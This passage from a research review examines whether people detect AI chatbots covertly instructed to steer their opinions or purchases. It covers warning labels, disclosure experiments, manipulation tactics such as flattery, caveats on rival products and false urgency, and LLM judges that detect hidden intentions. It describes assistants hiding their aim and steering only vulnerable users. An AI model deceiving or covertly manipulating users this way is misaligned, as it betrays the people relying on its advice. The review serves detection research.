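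The disclosure of intent affected awareness as well as opinions. People who saw the disclosure scored 0.7 points higher than those who saw only the AI label on a seven-point scale of persuasion knowledge, which included statements such as "my conversation partner was trying to influence my opinion on the policy". They also reported arguing back more in their heads. People who saw no label still averaged about 4.6, above the midpoint, partly because the researchers had told everyone that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. The objective was therefore only partly hidden, and revealing one that people had no reason to suspect might have a larger effect.

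Agreement that the chatbot "tried to manipulate me" was much lower, at about 2.6 with no label and 3.2 with the disclosure of intent. People who saw the disclosure had read a card saying the chatbot was instructed to change their minds and hide that it was doing so, yet on average they still disagreed that it had tried to manipulate them. Many people apparently don't consider a factual argument manipulation, whatever the motive behind it. A study that asked only about manipulation would have recorded most of them as unaware of the instructions they had read about a few minutes earlier.

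### A general warning

The disclosure of intent told people exactly what the chatbot was trying to do, which a dishonest company would keep to itself. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning that requires no inside knowledge. It said that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue.

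In the first of two experiments, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of fifteen political questions with Grok 4.5. The model nearly always argued against the participant's starting position. Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the model was instructed to argue.

Pooling both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced attitude change by 48.1%, with an interval of 37% to 59%. The size of the effect is less certain than that interval suggests. When they pooled the results in points instead of percentages, the reduction was 2.06 points, about a quarter of the average shift of 8.42 points without a warning. Warnings reduced attitude change under both calculations, but the two weight topics differently depending on how much people moved, and neither is obviously the right one.

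As in the DISARM experiment, the shift without a warning is also an imperfect baseline, because people who start with an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the second time. Here that counted as moving in the model's direction. A warning can't prevent this movement, so the warning may have removed a larger share of the real persuasion than the percentages imply.

In the second experiment, telling people which side the model would argue made little difference compared with a general warning. The general warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points and the specific one by 3.5. But the uncertainty in that comparison is about 3 points either way, almost as large as the effect of either warning, so the specific warning could be considerably better than the general one, or somewhat worse.

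### Why some warnings work and others don't

These results have to be reconciled with some disappointing ones. Telling writers that an autocomplete assistant was biased didn't reduce its effect on their opinions, and the "Sponsored" labels in the e-book experiment had at most a modest effect on choices.

Timing is the most popular explanation, and the DISARM debriefing gives it some support, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Orchinik and Rand's warning came before the conversation and still worked. Perhaps a warning works when people can connect it with something they later see. In a political chat, the entire conversation is the argument, so anyone who remembers the warning knows what it applies to. A writer who gets half a sentence at a time from the model has no obvious moment to apply the warning. If so, a warning needs to appear at the right moment only when the steering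 is hard to see.

The same reasoning may explain why the specific warning added so little. When a chatbot argues against someone's position, they can tell which side it favours within a reply or two. Nora's assistant discusses all four trackers but leans towards one, so telling her which one might help her much more than reminding her that chatbots can have motives.

Warnings also differ in how much new information they give people. "This is an AI" gave them almost none. "Sponsored" gave shoppers some information about a book but, as Salvi and colleagues suggest, didn't show them that the chatbot's arguments were part of the promotion. DISARM and the disclosure of intent both described what the chatbot itself was doing. The disclosure of intent also revealed that the chatbot was concealing its goal, which may have bothered people more than the goal did. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out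 that their experiment can't separate the effects of the disclosure's parts. DISARM has the same problem with more parts, since people received its notice, tags, explanations and summary together. The single notice after the third reply might have produced most of the effect. Adding an arm that saw only the notice would be easy and would show whether the other parts are needed.

Finally, a warning should change people's behaviour only if it gives them a reason to change. A shopper who learns that a chatbot was promoting a novel can still want the novel, because it is well liked and sounds interesting. A voter who learns that a chatbot was arguing for a policy can still find the evidence convincing, if it is true. But if Nora asks which tracker suits her and then learns that the assistant was trying to sell a subscription, its recommendation loses most of its value, because she was relying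 on its judgement. The harmful advice in the DISARM experiment is closer to Nora's case, which may be why the labels made such a large difference. Percentage reductions across these studies are therefore a misleading way to compare the quality of the warnings.

### When people recognise the aim and follow it anyway

The disclosure of intent gives the best available estimate of how far people move when they know the objective. About 79% of the people who saw the disclosure could recall it at the end. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that it reduced the shift by 8.6 points among those who remembered it, assuming it had no effect on those who had forgotten. If the people who remembered would otherwise have moved by the average of 13 points, they still moved four or five points in the intended direction.

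Poonsiriwong and colleagues report a similar result from the early shopping experiment by Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, in which people who correctly identified the steering still often chose the promoted product. Smith and colleagues cite research in which people felt more pressure to follow an adviser's recommendation after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, even though they trusted the recommendation less. Rejecting advice from someone who has just admitted a stake in it can feel like an accusation. It is an open question whether people feel this awkwardness with a chatbot.

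In the DISARM experiment, the labels lowered trust in the assistant's intentions by 0.84 standard deviations but willingness to act on its advice by only 0.52. Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that awareness alone shouldn't count as successful protection. The principle is sound, but the comparison is weak support for it because participants rated whether they planned to act on "at least some" of the advice. Someone can think an adviser is dishonest and still use one sensible tip.

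None of these experiments shows that awareness is what protected people. The labels might have worked by making users aware of the assistant's aim, but they could also have drawn attention away from its arguments or given people an excuse to keep the opinion they already had. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured persuasion knowledge only after people had given their final opinion, and they acknowledge that they can't establish a causal chain. Orchinik and Rand don't report whether warned participants were more likely to notice that the model was pushing a position.

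### Better judgement or general distrust

A warning that made people reject everything a chatbot suggested would stop covert steering, but they would also lose the good advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a definition of appropriate reliance under which people should be able to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference, so rejecting correct advice is also a failure.

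Suppose the researchers in Nora's shop test two warnings, and also include an honest assistant that recommends the tracker that suits the customer best. The invented figures below are the percentages of customers who follow the recommendation:

| | No warning | Warning A | Warning B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering assistant | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Honest assistant | 80% | 78% | 60% |

Both warnings reduce the steering assistant's influence by a third. Warning A helps customers tell the two assistants apart, while Warning B makes them follow both assistants less. The warnings would look equally good in an experiment without the honest assistant. The DISARM experiment and the experiments on disclosure of intent and political warnings had no honest assistant.

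Research on AI advice that is wrong by accident suggests this is a real danger. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 400 people solved logic and estimation problems with AI help. The researchers tried a standing disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer. Each reduced reliance on wrong answers in at least some conditions, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance.

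Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, come closer to testing both kinds of advice. They had 274 people either watch a video on the history of AI or play the role of a language model in training, in a tutorial that included examples of persuasion and manipulation. Each participant then talked with one of three chatbots. One asked for donations to Save the Children, one tried to get money by any means for no particular cause, and one recommended hotels, some marked as "Featured".

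The tutorial lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%. The success rate fell for all three chatbots, including the one collecting for charity, which looks like general resistance. But people who paid gave more to the charity after the tutorial ($72 on average, compared with $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43, compared with $61). Fan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people distinguished between the requests. These averages cover only the people who chose to pay, and each combination of tutorial and chatbot had only about 45 participants, including those who didn't pay. The averages are too uncertain to outweigh the fall in the success rate, which is itself only just significant.

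Questions about general trust in AI provide some indirect evidence. Orchinik and Rand found that their warning lowered this trust by 0.8 points on a 100-point scale (interval −2.4 to +0.7). The interval rules out a large loss of general trust, but people can keep a good opinion of AI and still dismiss the honest chatbot in front of them. In the DISARM experiment, agreement that AI assistants are honest about what they are trying to do fell by about half a point on a 7-point scale in both groups. Belief that assistants have their users' best interests at heart fell by 0.4 points with labels and hardly at all without them. By then the researchers had told everyone about the manipulation, so the labels seem to have added some general suspicion beyond any caused by that disclosure.

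The most direct test would cross the type of assistant (steering or honest) with the presence or absence of a warning. Researchers could then calculate d′ for the suspicion reports with and without the warning, and check whether people still took the honest assistant's advice. Smith and colleagues calculated that 260 people would be enough to detect the effect they expected from labels. If a warning reduced the steering assistant's influence more than the honest assistant's by that same amount, detecting the difference would take about four times as many people, because there are twice as many arms and each needs to be twice as large.

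Labels like DISARM's raise a further difficulty. An accurate tool adds no labels when the assistant is honest, so people could tell an honest assistant from a steering one by the labels alone. To test for this, researchers could put some false labels on an honest assistant's replies. If people then gave it the same bias rating as the steering assistant, their ratings would reflect the labels and not the conversation. A second conversation without labels would show whether people had learned to recognise steering or only to read the labels.

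Poonsiriwong and colleagues may already have the data for a small version of this test. Their participants also made choices after neutral replies, which the researchers included so that a choice wouldn't always follow a manipulative message. If people who saw the dismissable alert rejected more of the chatbot's suggestions after neutral replies too, the alert made them warier of its suggestions in general. Because the alert often appeared on replies that were scripted as neutral, the researchers could also compare what people did after a false alarm with what they did when no alert appeared.

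## What gives covert steering away

Some people notice a hidden objective without any warning, but it is hard to establish what tips them off. A steering assistant usually differs from an honest one in several ways at once, and people who felt pushed seldom say which remark made them feel that way. For most of the likely clues, the only evidence is correlations or comments from a few participants. The best experimental evidence is about how openly the assistant pushes.

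### Open pushing

In the e-book experiment, 22.3% of shoppers reported bias when the chatbot promoted the sponsored books openly, compared with 14.6% when it was instructed to be subtle. To find out what the chatbot had done differently, Salvi and colleagues analysed the book descriptions from 1,207 conversations. Three language models checked each description for eleven sales strategies, six that promote a book and five that disparage it. A strategy counted as present only if all three models agreed. On a sample that two researchers had coded by hand, the models' labels closely matched the researchers' (a kappa of 0.88).

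The table shows how differently the chatbot treated the sponsored books and the others in the same conversation:

| | Open persuasion | Subtle persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Tied sponsored books to the shopper's tastes more often | by 65 points | by 33 points |
| Attached caveats to the other books more often | by 55 points | by 38 points |
| Gave the other books flat, minimal descriptions more often | by 42 points | by 8 points |
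| Wrote longer descriptions of sponsored books | by 67 words | by 29 words |

The flat descriptions nearly disappeared, as expected, because the chatbot was instructed to describe all five books at similar length. The caveats declined least. A remark that a novel starts slowly sounds candid, so a chatbot can keep making such remarks without seeming to sell anything. Caveats were also the strategy most strongly associated with choosing a sponsored book, ahead of flat descriptions and appeals to the shopper's tastes. If caveats did influence shoppers the most, the subtle chatbot cut back least on its most effective tactic.

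However, these associations concern what shoppers chose, and a tactic can sell well even when people notice it. The researchers assigned some shoppers to a chatbot told to be subtle, but they did not assign the individual strategies, so the chatbot may have used more caveats with shoppers who were already easier to sway. The comparison suggests that the changes together made complaints rarer, but it does not show which change mattered. Salvi and colleagues could get an early indication of that from their existing data by checking whether shoppers who saw the most lopsided descriptions were more likely to report bias.

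In the open arm, the chatbot used superlatives or emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books. Such language may well have been the most obvious sign of a sales pitch, but almost every conversation contained it, so there is hardly any variation from which to estimate its effect.

Two experiments from other settings also varied how an assistant went about its task. Among the chatbots that collected personal details, people distrusted the blunt ones more than the sympathetic one, although all of them asked for details at similar rates. In the trial by Sabour and colleagues, more shoppers mentioned manipulation when the steering assistant also had a list of psychological tactics, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Together with the e-book results, these experiments make it fairly likely that people notice blatant steering more, but they are much weaker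 evidence about which blatant feature people react to.

### Repetition, missing alternatives and urgency

Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 people while developing their warnings. The interviewees often noticed the steering in the early, blatant version of the assistant, and then had little interest in the interface's explanations. The main experiment used a subtler version that could use at most one tactic per reply, had to drop any tactic or incentive after three uses, and backed off when the user resisted.

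These rules suggest that the researchers thought repetition and persistence had given the early assistant away. The guess is reasonable, but they didn't test the changes separately, and they used reactions to the early assistant to revise it rather than treating them as findings. The 12 people also weren't typical users. They came from the researchers' own networks, all had or were working towards a degree, and an on-screen notice had told them the chatbot could be manipulative.

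Some users in the main experiment complained about the same features. One felt steered towards a single option, and another wrote "could you stop pushing the paid apps". By Smith and colleagues' classification, users named a pattern of steering across the conversation in 61 of 1,927 messages. They asked whether the assistant was being manipulative at that moment in only 22, and ordered it to stop in 8. So people who challenged the assistant's motives mostly did so after a pattern had built up. But all these messages come from the group that saw warning labels and a running count of manipulative replies, so these users may have learned of the pattern from the interface before they noticed it themselves.

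Another 106 messages asked for other options or a different point of view, such as "what are the other ways?" Some users may have been suspicious, while others presumably just didn't like the first suggestion. The researchers sensibly kept these requests separate from accusations.

A company can easily remove this clue by having the assistant mention every option. The e-book chatbots always showed five books, and the steering assistants in the trial by Sabour and colleagues had instructions to discuss every option. Nora's assistant mentions all four trackers. If she thinks a full list means the assistant is fair, she may not notice that three of the four descriptions give her no reason to buy.

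Several studies include urgency, a familiar sales trick, among their tactics. Shen and colleagues gave their assistants a tactic based on scarcity and the fear of missing out. Researchers at Google DeepMind told one version of their model to use false urgency, but they bundled it with several other techniques. These studies don't show whether time pressure makes people suspicious of a chatbot. An easy test would be to have two otherwise identical assistants recommend the same tracker, with only one adding that the offer ends tonight.

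### Conflict with what people know

People often notice something wrong with advice without questioning the adviser. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, users disputed the substance of what the assistant said in 28.4% of messages and challenged its motives in 4.6%. Most objections to substance were about the assistant's reasoning (12.7% of all messages) or about the advice not fitting the user's own situation or values (12.0%). Users asked for sources or proof in only 1.1% of messages.

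If Nora tells the assistant that she already pays for two subscriptions, she is objecting to the band. She may also have begun to wonder whose interests the assistant serves, but her message doesn't show it. The 4.6% of messages that challenged the assistant's motives comes to about 89 messages from a group of 238 people. Even if each came from a different person, at most 37% of the group made such a challenge during the conversation.

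Some correlational evidence suggests that people become suspicious when an assistant contradicts their prior beliefs. Writers in the first autocomplete experiment complained more about an assistant they disagreed with, and Sabour and colleagues' participants mentioned manipulation somewhat more often after discussing purchases, where they could check prices and reviews. Neither comparison separates the effect of the conflict from other differences. Researchers could test that effect directly by giving a random half of participants an independent product review to read before they talk to the assistant.

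Prior knowledge helps less when the assistant says nothing false. In the openly persuasive e-book arm, a shopper who caught only outright errors would have missed nearly all of the selling. Demonstrably false praise was only 3 points more common for sponsored books than for the others, but plausible claims that the catalogue couldn't confirm, such as those about a book's critical reception, were 43 points more common.

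### Flattery, human-like claims and other visible tactics

Poonsiriwong and colleagues reported their results separately for each of the five tactics that their chatbot used. Each tactic appeared twice per person, which gives 300 messages per row:

| | Messages flagged | Suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|
| Claims of human feelings or memories | 14.0% | 73.3% |
| Flattery | 4.0% | 77.0% |
| Favouring one named option | about 7% | 29.3% |
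| Slipping in a topic the user hadn't raised | 2.0% | 68.0% |
| Encouraging something harmful or careless | 2.0% | 60.0% |

(The 7% is calculated from the other rows and the overall flagging rate.) The percentages in the first row don't establish the researchers' conclusion that recognising a tactic didn't reliably help people resist it, because they don't show whether the people who flagged a claim were also the ones who followed the suggestion. Participants flagged 42 of the 300 human-like claims and followed the chatbot's suggestion 220 times. Even if everyone who flagged a claim had then rejected the suggestion, the other 258 cases could account for all 220. Testing the conclusion would require comparing how often people followed the suggestion when they had flagged the message and when they hadn't, though the two groups might also differ in other ways.

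It is also unclear how much the flattery influenced anyone. The chatbot paid a compliment and then made a suggestion, and many participants would presumably have accepted a sensible idea for a trip to Paris without the compliment. Only the third row involves a choice between two named options, and there the favoured option lost most of the time. People may have resisted the warm description, or they may have ignored it and compared the two hotels' prices and ratings.

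The study also didn't randomise the order of the tactics. The harmful suggestions always came last, when participants may have been tired, so fatigue may explain their low flagging rate more than subtlety does.

The tactics were visible to readers who were looking for them. Two of the researchers read a sample of the chatbot's messages without knowing which ones were supposed to be manipulative. Each found a tactic in 45 of the 51 messages where the script called for one, and in only 2 of the 99 neutral ones. Participants who had read the same five categories beforehand flagged only about a tenth of the scripted tactics, but they were also planning a trip, while the researchers were only looking for tactics.

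### Who notices

Poonsiriwong and colleagues also looked for personal traits associated with noticing manipulation. People who did better on a 20-item test of susceptibility to misinformation flagged slightly more of the manipulative messages, but the correlation was weak (0.19), and test scores account for less than 4% of the variation in flagging. The correlation also depends heavily on about 30 people, because everyone else flagged no manipulative messages.

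The same test scores were almost uncorrelated with following the chatbot's suggestions (−0.07). The researchers suggest that recognising manipulation and resisting it may depend on different traits. They may be right, but with 150 participants the 95% interval for this correlation runs from about −0.23 to 0.09, so the data don't rule out that the test predicts resistance as well as it predicts flagging.

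Trust in AI had somewhat stronger correlations. People who trusted AI more reported less awareness of dark patterns (−0.33) and followed more of the chatbot's suggestions (0.22). These correlations correspond to about 11% and 5% of the variation. The researchers measured trust only afterwards, so the second correlation may also reflect the reverse effect, because accepting the suggestions and liking the resulting trip might have increased someone's trust in AI. Both Salvi and colleagues and Smith and colleagues asked about attitudes to AI before the conversation, so they could test the relationship without this problem.

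There is little evidence that knowing about AI helps people notice covert steering. In the experiment with politically slanted chatbots, people who claimed above-average knowledge were swayed slightly less on some topics, but that result was tentative and concerned influence rather than detection. Smith and colleagues' participants rated their understanding of AI at 4.08 out of 5 on average. Those who got no warnings still gave the assistant an average bias rating near the middle of the scale, so high self-rated understanding didn't make the group as a whole very suspicious. This makes sense, because Nora could know how a language model works without knowing what the shop had written in its system prompt.

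How people responded during a conversation may be more informative than their traits. In the DISARM group, people who more often went along with the assistant moved further towards its objective (a correlation of 0.28), while those who more often expressed disbelief, discomfort or anger moved less (−0.22). Disputing the substance of the advice was more weakly associated with moving less (−0.13). Challenging the assistant's motives was not reliably associated with movement in either direction (−0.08), but so few messages did this that the analysis could easily have missed a modest benefit. People who find advice unconvincing are likely both to argue and to move less, so these correlations don't show that arguing protects anyone.

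### What a careful reader can find in one conversation

Shoppers can't fairly be blamed for missing manipulation if people who study it can't find it in a transcript. Smith and colleagues tried to label tactics from the text alone and failed. Two of the researchers agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model hardly agreed with them at all (kappas of 0.010 to 0.106).

Yet the same team agreed well when classifying users' messages. Three of them sorted the messages into 16 kinds of response and reached 0.82 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure of agreement. Practice probably explains part of the difference, since they had first refined those categories on 30 conversations. But users' replies are also easier to classify. "Provide citations" is plainly a demand for evidence, whereas the wording of "many people in your position find this helpful" may not show whether it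 is pressure to conform or relevant information.

Shen and colleagues' validation study suggests that readers can tell where a conversation is heading more easily than they can identify the tactic in each reply. Two trained raters chose the same tactic for only 55% of 98 replies, but they agreed well on how strongly the assistant was pursuing a hidden incentive (an alpha of 0.80 across 17 conversations). On a five-point scale, the steered conversations averaged about 4.5 and the neutral ones about 1.4.

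At least some steered conversations therefore contain enough evidence for a suspicious reader to detect the steering. But the sample was small, and the raters knew to look for hidden incentives. Only the steering assistants had manipulation tactics to use, which also made the two kinds easier to tell apart. Still, the pattern makes sense. Nora might not be able to say whether the coffee comparison was framing, reassurance or a joke, but she could notice that every answer ended with a reason to buy the band.

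### Automated detectors

Shen and colleagues also tested existing methods of automated detection by having GPT-4o score all 1,035 of their conversations in nine ways, using prompts from earlier research on deception, manipulation and persuasion. Eight of the scores had almost no correlation with the size of people's belief shifts (between −0.05 and 0.04). The ninth, an overall rating of persuasiveness, was weakly correlated with it (0.14).

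This is good evidence against using such scores to estimate how much a conversation influenced someone. It isn't evidence that the detectors missed manipulation, because an assistant can try to manipulate someone without changing their beliefs, and neutral conversations also changed some people's beliefs. To test detection itself, the researchers could check whether the scores separated the steered conversations from the neutral ones. They also asked participants how manipulative the assistant had seemed, so they could check whether people and software flagged the same conversations.

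*Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, first released in January 2026) tested detection directly. The researchers used two small language models to answer 4,000 prompts. Half of the replies contained a "hidden intention" from one of ten categories, such as promoting a product, slanting a political answer or exploiting emotions. The researchers made these behaviours overt and confined each to a single reply, so they should have been easy to detect. Ten larger models then judged the replies. In one version the judge knew which category to look for, and in another it had only a general description of manipulation.

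Three of the judges illustrate the results. The values of d′ are approximate, because they come from error rates averaged over the ten categories:

| | Knew the category: missed / false alarms | d′ | Didn't know: missed / false alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12% / 10% | 2.5 | 20% / 19% | 1.7 |
| o3 | 22% / 10% | 2.1 | 52% / 3% | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7% / 15% | 2.5 | 2% / 66% | 1.6 |

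Srivastav and colleagues describe o3 and Claude Opus 4 as having opposite weaknesses: one missed half of the hidden intentions, and the other wrongly flagged two-thirds of the innocent replies. Measured by d′, they were about equally good at telling the two kinds of reply apart and differed mainly in how readily they flagged a reply. All three judges did better when they knew what to look for. An auditor who suspects a shop of pushing subscriptions should therefore ask the judge about that rather than about manipulation in general.

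Some of the false alarms may have been correct, because a reply could contain a hidden intention other than the one the researchers planted. The categories also cover more than covert steering, such as excessive caution and insecure code.

As with people's suspicions, most of a judge's alarms are false when steering is rare. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 replies contain a hidden intention and the judge isn't told which kind to expect. At the rates in the table, GPT-4.1 would catch 80 of them and wrongly flag about 1,900 other replies, so only about 4% of its alarms would be right. About 14% of o3's alarms would be right, but o3 would miss more than half of the hidden intentions.

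These judges date from 2025. A later revision of the study added the newer GPT-5.4, which raised fewer false alarms than GPT-4.1 but missed more cases, for a d′ of about 1.9. The researchers conclude that more capable models don't close the gap, but this d′ is a small improvement, and models released since then may do better still.

### Comparing many conversations

A judge can't tell from a single recommendation whether it was steered if the steered and honest versions are identical. If a customer wants exactly what the subscription band offers and doesn't mind the fee, an honest assistant and one told to push the band would both recommend it, perhaps in the same words. Similarly, when one of five displayed books was sponsored at random, the sponsored book would have been the best match for an e-book shopper about a fifth of the time.

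The difference between the two assistants appears when customers with different needs ask for recommendations. Suppose an honest assistant would recommend each of the four trackers to a quarter of customers, while the steering assistant recommends the band to 60%. A single recommendation of the band is weak evidence of steering, because the steering assistant is only 2.4 times as likely to make it. In 20 independent conversations, the steering assistant would recommend the band about 12 times and the honest one about 5 times. The honest assistant would recommend it 12 or more times in only about one in a thousand sets of 20 conversations.

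The e-book experiment shows why steering can be detected in averages but not in a single chat. An honest chatbot with strong opinions might write much more about its favourite book and attach caveats to the rest, so any one conversation could look as lopsided as a sales pitch. But because sponsorship was random, over hundreds of conversations an honest chatbot would treat sponsored books the same as others on average. The subtle chatbot wrote 29 extra words per sponsored book, which is strong evidence of steering to a researcher who has all the transcripts and the list of sponsors. Each shopper saw only a few descriptions and didn't know which books were sponsored.

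Outside the laboratory, nobody knows how often an honest assistant would recommend the band, which might be the best tracker for most people. Auditors could test for steering without knowing that rate by sending the same request twice with the product names swapped. If the assistant recommends the same name both times, it favours the brand. Nobody has to label a tactic or judge a sentence, but the tester must control the product information, which a shop's customers can't do.

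Professional auditors looking for an objective that researchers have planted in a model may have much better access than Nora, who has only a chat window. Srivastav and colleagues, for example, point to work that traces a model's behaviour back to its training data.

Srivastav and colleagues also suggest auditing across many interactions for future research. This would work best for steering that affects everyone, such as pushing one product on all of a shop's customers. They cite research in which a model answered most users properly but steered those who seemed vulnerable. Auditors who posed as confident, well-informed shoppers could send such a model thousands of requests and find nothing wrong.
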